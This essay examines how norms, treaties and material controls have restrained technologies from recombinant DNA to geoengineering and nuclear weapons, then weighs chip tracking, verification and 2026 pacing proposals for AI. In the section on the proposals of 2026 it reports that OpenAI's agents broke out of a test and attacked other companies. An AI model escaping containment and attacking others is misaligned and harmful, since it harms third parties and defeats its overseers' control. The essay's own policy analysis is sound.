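The clearest example of a norm stopping work that people badly wanted to do comes from biology. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments.

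As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. They continued to rule out the most dangerous ones. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines for the researchers it funded.

The experiments were feasible and scientists had reason to want to be first, so neither difficulty nor weak demand can explain this pause. By 1978, researchers had used the same methods to make human insulin in bacteria. But conditions were unusually favourable to a pause. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public money, and the people asking for the pause were leaders of the field. They were also asking only for a temporary halt. Scientists who expect to resume an experiment within a year may be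 willing to wait, but they might not be willing to give it up for good.

### Human cloning

In 1996, researchers in Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep, a clone of an adult. President Clinton responded by barring federal money for human cloning, and other governments took similar steps. In 1998, the physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone a person anyway. "If I don't do it, someone else will," he wrote. In February 2001, *Wired* predicted that someone would clone a human within 12 months. The president of Infigen, a biotechnology company, told the magazine that the job was "too bloody easy" and that somebody had probably done it already.

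Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Karpf thinks a scientific breakthrough takes laboratories, years of work and colleagues who catch one another's mistakes, whereas the forecasters wrongly imagined a lone genius breaking the rules. Private investors rarely pay for such uncertain research, so little of it happens without public money.

Cloning was also difficult. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, each using one egg. If human cloning were equally inefficient and each donor supplied ten eggs, a team would need about 28 donors for one baby, as well as women willing to risk many failed pregnancies.

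But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Companies now clone dogs and horses for paying customers, and in 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced that they had cloned monkeys. Breeders accept a failure rate that would horrify people if the failures were children, so the technical problem is so serious largely because of a moral standard.

Demand for cloned children seems weak too. Most people who need help to have a child can use IVF, and Karpf says the case for copying a whole person was never very compelling. The norm probably made the biggest difference by keeping public money and competent scientists away, but it didn't have to overcome a large market.

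### The babies that nobody was supposed to edit

A child born from a gene-edited embryo can pass the changes on to its own children. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit said that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. The norm was clear, and most researchers accepted it.

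In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The court found that his team had forged ethical review documents.

The norm failed even though there was little medical need for what he did. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had a safe way to prevent a father from infecting his child. Cost did not stop him, because the editing tool, CRISPR, is cheap, and fertility clinics already knew how to create and implant embryos. He kept most people from learning about the work until it was too late to stop it. He also seems to have expected admiration. Someone who thinks he will eventually be proved right may be willing to accept his colleagues' anger.

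The rarity of such cases still shows the norm's effect. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued genetically modifying people, even though it might give them an economic advantage and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. Weak demand is again part of the reason, since couples at risk of passing on a disease can often test their embryos and choose a healthy one.

Commercial pressure on the norm is growing. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics, a New York company, aims to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Unlike He Jiankui, who broke the norm in secret, the company hopes to persuade people that they no longer need it.

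### Dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight away from Earth to counter global warming, most often by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and that the world would gain roughly a thousand times as much. The estimate assumes that the method works and that its side effects, such as possible shifts in rainfall, are fairly small.

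For a long time, scientists avoided even writing about solar geoengineering, but the taboo gave way soon after one eminent scientist broke it. O'Callaghan (2026), in *'It's extremely controversial'*, quotes the climate scientist Jessica Wan, who says that people saw the idea as a way to deter efforts to cut emissions. Researchers published only one or two papers a year on it until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an article calling for research. By 2009, they were publishing more than 50 a year.

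Outdoor experiments were slower to follow. According to AEI's *The promise of geoengineering*, a Harvard team planned a balloon launch from northern Sweden in 2021. The activist Greta Thunberg, the board of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of the region, opposed it, and the launch never took place. In Alameda, California, city officials shut down an experiment that sprayed sea salt to brighten clouds. Neither experiment could have changed the climate. Katharine Ricke, a geoengineering researcher quoted in Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), thinks people are mainly anxious about what such experiments would lead to.

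Opponents of geoengineering experiments often say that nobody has shown the technology to be safe. AI Impacts replies that the evidence is missing because opponents have prevented the research. This makes the norm against experiments very stable, but people could be rejecting a useful technology without ever finding out.

The norm explains the lack of experiments much better than it explains why nobody has actually cooled the planet. The global benefit would be huge, but AI Impacts puts the net gain to a large country at only about $10 billion a year. A coastal city can protect itself for the same money or less with flood defences, and an oil company would gain only marginally. Deployment is also not urgent, because the particles would act within months or years and warming will do most of its damage later.

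We may soon see how much the norm against solar geoengineering was holding back. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit on deliberate climate intervention in Reykjavik. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) contrasts this with the mood a few years earlier, when hundreds of researchers signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering research. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the start-up Stardust hopes to sell to governments. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage from the technology. It will be hard to shame a government that cares more about that advantage than about its reputation among climate scientists.

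Cost may still restrain smaller actors after the taboo has gone. Stardust's $75 million is less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of what one year of geoengineering would cost. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate.

### Is it defeatist to say that technology can't be stopped?

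Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, said in 1998 that "whatever can be done, will be done". Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, has argued for a version of this view. Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes its argument at length and attacks it. Mechanize points out that separate civilisations have often invented the same things. It says people could restrict nuclear energy only because they had coal, oil and gas instead. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Mechanize concludes that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now".

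Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. He also thinks the theory is impossible to refute, because Mechanize can say that a technology's advantages weren't decisive if people give it up, and that it was inevitable if they adopt it late. He adds that a company trying to recruit talented engineers has an obvious reason to tell them that refusing would make no difference. That is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

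The point about substitutes still holds despite these objections. Would-be parents can use IVF instead of cloning, and governments can cut emissions instead of dimming the sun. Recombinant DNA had no good substitute, and scientists gave up the restricted experiments for only a few months. These few cases suggest that norms can hold back a technology for decades when people have another way to get most of what they want, but may otherwise delay it only briefly.

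A temporary delay can still be valuable, though Grace thinks people too often assume it is worthless. If a defence against a dangerous virus would take eight years to develop, a norm that postpones the virus's creation for ten could save everyone the virus would have killed.

Confident predictions that a technology will spread are often wrong, too. Brown and Duguid recall that, as late as 1974, nuclear experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. They also describe genetically modified crops, which quickly went from seeming unstoppable to being a commercial liability. One company earned less than $1 million licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize contaminated other crops.

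Believing that restraint is futile can also make it futile. A scientist who thinks, like Seed, that someone else will do the work anyway has no reason to accept the drawbacks of refusing, and if enough scientists think so, the norm collapses. Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that complete determinism leaves out the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. Humanity isn't a very coordinated agent at present, but if it became one, it would have more power to choose which technologies to develop.

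### Would norms restrain AI?

AI Impacts hopes that people will come to see building AI in defiance of regulations as no less villainous than building an illegal nuclear reactor, but it gives several reasons for pessimism. Thousands of people have already built careers on AI, so it is too late for the kind of taboo that kept geoengineering out of the journals. Companies expect to keep much of the value that AI creates, so the temptation to build it is more direct than it was with nuclear power. Dangerous AI projects are also harder to recognise than a half-built nuclear power station, because a data centre training a dangerous AI may look just like one updating a search engine.

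The number of breaches people can tolerate may matter even more. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as risky as one, so a norm that halves the number built removes about half the risk. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, the norm would have to restrain every developer. Suppose ten developers could build such a system, and norms kept each one's chance of doing so to 1% a year. The chance that at least one would build it is nearly 10% in the first year and 63% over ten years.

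## Can technologies that norms fail to restrain be suppressed?

The hardest technology to suppress would be so cheap, easy to hide or valuable that disapproval wouldn't stop people from developing it, and so harmful that a single defector could cause a disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines such a technology, a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the method secret. But he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and the explanation would have spread the secret.

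If a nuclear bomb could be made from easily obtained materials such as glass, a government could close every physics department, but some of the dismissed physicists would work out why. It could confiscate all the glass, but there would still be fragments everywhere. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that a real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce.

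### Will people eventually develop everything they can?

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Even if nobody pursues a technology directly, general progress may open another route to the same capability, or make the technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort succeeds.

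The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular inventions. A ban on one method of enriching uranium could last forever without refuting it, as long as people could enrich uranium another way. The conjecture would be false if a physically possible capability were too difficult to reach however long people tried, or if people carried on with research but never developed the only technology that could provide some important capability. A permanently successful ban on such a technology would be an example, but we could never be sure a ban was permanent, because one that has lasted 80 years might still fail later.

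Suppression could be worthwhile even if the conjecture is true, because the conjecture doesn't cover when people will obtain a capability or whether they will use it. Japan could almost certainly build nuclear weapons but hasn't. The order of inventions also matters, since a vaccine is much more useful if it arrives before the virus.

### What would make the world vulnerable?

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no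 authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear war in which the side that strikes first is safe |
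| 2b | Very many people gain by doing something slightly harmful | Much more severe global warming |
| 0 | People cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Experts have made large mistakes about new weapons, so the accidental type is less far-fetched than it may look. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

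Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computers or anything else. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear bombs and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar. One reader objected that someone who steals a bomb doesn't pay what it cost to build. Hanson's point is a good reason to doubt that the danger has been growing steadily, but a single discovery could increase it without any earlier trend.

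### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks that if anybody could make a devastating weapon, states would need to intercept people before they used it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If one success would destroy civilisation, the police would have a 99% chance of stopping all 8,000 only if each person's chance of succeeding were below about one in 800,000.

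Reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction would help less than it seems. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group to 5,000 would lower the risk by only about 7.5%. Bostrom gives a similar estimate of 5% or 10%.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs examine the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's output. But even if the programs wrongly flagged each person only once in ten years, the officers would face more than two million false alarms a day.

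Policing at home wouldn't stop a government from launching a nuclear attack. Bostrom considers preventing such attacks with an authority strong enough to make states cooperate when the stakes are extreme. Some dangers would require both domestic policing and this kind of authority. If a single homemade virus could kill billions, one country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everybody else.

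Bostrom also argues that waiting until a danger appears may be too late, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a blogger might publish the recipe for a weapon tomorrow. States could build the system in advance and keep it on standby. He concedes that even a standby system could make oppression more likely, because a later government could switch it on.

An authority with such powers is itself an agent with great optimisation power. Suppose civilisation has a 99% chance of being devastated by default and the authority reliably prevents it. Preventing the devastation scores 6.6 bits, but this greatly understates what the authority could do, because it could use the same equipment to find a bomb-maker, a journalist or the organisers of a strike. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only what nearly everyone opposes, but a government with the equipment could ignore that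 restriction.

The containment problem therefore returns. Limits can't contain an authority that nobody can resist, so people would have to trust its motives and those of its successors. If each new government had a 2% chance of abusing the system, the chance that at least one of 25 would do so would be about 40%.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that such an authority would represent humanity. They warn that a global security elite might act in humanity's name while extending existing international hierarchies. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that repression may create more people who want to destroy civilisation. If surveillance stopped nine attackers in ten but made ten times as many people want to attack, just as many attackers would get through. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body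 Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after the Cultural Revolution ruins her life. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel can't show how large the effect would be.

Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that people can avoid the dangerous ones. This would require much less power over individuals. But a good map would also help anyone looking for a weapon, and it would probably miss discoveries as surprising as the nuclear chain reaction.

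Bostrom says he isn't judging whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh the harms. I think the danger of abuse is a strong reason to look first for a form of suppression that a less powerful authority could carry out. Inspectors who measure stocks of uranium, for example, don't need to monitor everyone's private conversations.

### What past bans achieved

Secrecy did little to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Spies helped, but Bostrom reports that without them the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two.

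Controlling materials, together with treaties, has worked much better. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them now, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium to make them. Enrichment plants are expensive and fairly hard to hide, so inspectors can look for them.

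Nuclear weapons technology has still spread. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold uranium enrichment technology to other countries, including Libya. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Better technology could also make control harder. Bostrom recommends discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, because it could lead to smaller plants that use less energy and are easier to build and conceal.

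The treaty has confined nuclear weapons but not eliminated them. The world had about 70,000 warheads at the peak in 1986. Bostrom estimates that getting rid of most of them could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but several decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. The states that could have agreed to disarm thought they needed the weapons.

Chemical weapons are much cheaper. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans them outright and provides for inspections. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013, but the convention's investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. A small group can make sarin too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used it to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The ban has probably worked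 as well as it has partly because armies can usually do more damage with ordinary explosives.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. Biological weapons would have been harder to inspect for than nuclear weapons, because a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons.

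A better approach may be to license the few suppliers of something that a weapon-maker needs. Bostrom suggests that governments could have a small number of closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. Those companies could check orders for dangerous sequences. This works only while the machines remain hard to build.

The most successful ban covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Since countries adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they have phased out about 99% of the substances it covers. A few large companies made most of these chemicals and could sell substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join and created a fund to help poorer members change over.

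Even this ban was violated. In 2018, researchers led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Other scientists used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The increase was less than a twentieth of what the world had released each year in the 1980s, so the ozone layer could withstand the breach for a few years.

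These cases suggest that suppression works best when the technology depends on something scarce, outsiders can detect breaches, and would-be users have an acceptable substitute or little to gain. It also helps if a few breaches do only limited harm. The ozone agreement had all these advantages. The nuclear treaty has had the first two, and some states also promised to defend others, which gave the protected states less reason to build their own bombs. The biological convention had no good way to detect breaches, and the Soviet Union ignored it.

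### Are imperfect bans worth having?

Bostrom argued in 2002 that preventing the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. He accepted that imperfect rules might be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals. But he said that if tiny self-replicating robots could spread through the natural environment, even one breach of the rules could be terminal.

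Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this is too dismissive of bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which are useful even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He adds that opposition can reduce a technology's commercial potential by raising its cost, as it did with nuclear power.

An imperfect ban is a good defence when harm grows with the number of breaches, but like a norm, it isn't enough when a single breach could be catastrophic.

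*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple, cheap method by which an ordinary person or small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Some recipes might be extremely hard to defend against, whatever other technologies people had. Nielsen thinks that if there were an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth, the only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that led to it. He considers that example implausible, but takes self-replicating machines more seriously.

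An imperfect ban can still delay such a disaster. Suppose the chance that somebody releases a virus that would kill everyone is 10% a year without a ban and 1% with one. The ban then raises the chance of getting through 20 years from 12% to 82%. If researchers develop a reliable defence in that time, the delay may be as good as prevention. If no defence is possible, the ban has to last indefinitely, and even at 1% a year the chance of getting through 200 years is only 13%.

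Bostrom therefore recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. It can be hard to tell which are which. Even a missile shield might make a country more willing to attack, because it would feel safe behind it. Nielsen points out that Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it might reduce other risks. Nielsen suspects few people would now agree. Governments can more safely support work whose protective use is much clearer, such as monitoring disease outbreaks. But Nielsen notes that even vaccines could help an attacker who kept them from the other side.

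### Could people suppress dangerous AI?

AI could create more than one type of vulnerability. A system that helped anyone design a deadly virus would let individuals cause mass destruction. A race between developers is more like the dangerous first strike, because each developer may gain by going ahead even if all would be safer going slowly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position this way.

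The strongest reason to think control is possible is that advanced AI needs specialised chips, which few companies can make. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced equipment for printing circuits. The United States began pressing for limits on ASML's sales to China in 2018. Nielsen thinks rivals could eventually copy the machines, but that doing so might take well over a decade.

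A government or international body could therefore record who buys the chips, and license and inspect large data centres, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that international AI agreements can feasibly be verified, and that research now could make verification cheaper and less of a threat to states' secrets. Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. A drone that carries its own chips is harder to monitor than a data centre, which can't move and can use as much electricity as a town.

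Counting chips doesn't show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or a harmless one. Developers might also divide the training among several data centres. If 100 equally large centres each hid 1% of their chips, the hidden chips would add up to one whole centre's worth, though the links between them would be slow.

Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for a lasting ban, because any limit on computation has to keep falling to have the same effect, and a lower limit covers more people. Inspectors may have to watch a dozen companies if training a dangerous model costs a billion dollars, but they will have to watch thousands if the cost falls to a million. The suppressor will then start to need the powers that made the High-tech Panopticon worrying.

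Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. The best are only months behind the leading systems, and nobody can recall a model once people have copies. This gap gives everyone else some time to prepare. If a leading company finds that its newest model can break into banks' computer systems, the banks may have a few months to repair their software before anyone can download a model that can do the same.

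Slowing the leading developers might also slow those behind them, who learn partly from the leaders' models, for example through distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

### The proposals of 2026

Calls for restraint became much more common in 2026, including from AI companies. *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. He added that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to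 adapt.

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means to deliberately slow automated AI development. They weren't asking for a slowdown yet, as the blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This seems a sensible first step, because nobody can enforce an agreement without a way to check compliance.

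In a letter published in September (New York State Assembly, 2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. A voluntary framework would be quick to start, but each company would have the same reason to break it as it now has to race.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

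According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. If a company normally takes 120 days to build a new model with the help of the last one, a 14-day wait would slow it by about 10%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 33–43%. The real effect would probably be smaller, since staff could keep working with the older model during the wait. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the one it wants the law to require, which suggests that a company in a race is willing to do little alone.

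The plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic, as Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. The Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping rules to benefit itself. The charge is plausible for compulsory assessments and testing, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new competitor. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would mainly slow companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Amodei's financial interest is a reason to have someone else draft the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would fail.

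Others want a ban on superintelligence. In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, called for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people can do it safely. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to the magazine *Reason* (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

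The magazine's complaint about the precursor traits is serious, but the problem is hard to avoid. A law that applies only once a system is clearly superintelligent may come too late, so a ban has to cover something that exists earlier and may also be useful. A narrow ban on AI that improves AI would have the same problem, since leading companies already use models to write much of their code. An American ban also wouldn't bind developers in other countries, though American control over the chip supply would give the government some influence over them.

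In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Andy Burnham will use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The checks will determine whether it restrains anyone. The compact could work somewhat like the nuclear treaty if inspectors can enter data centres and members lose access to chips when they cheat, but it will be closer to the convention on biological weapons if members only report on themselves.

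None of these proposals includes a way to stop everyone permanently, and the waiting period isn't meant to. Its value depends on what people do with the extra two or three months. Evaluators could find a dangerous ability, and software companies could repair the flaws it exploits. If the danger had no remedy, the government could block the next round of training. But unless other countries did the same, blocking it in California would postpone the danger only until the next developer caught up.
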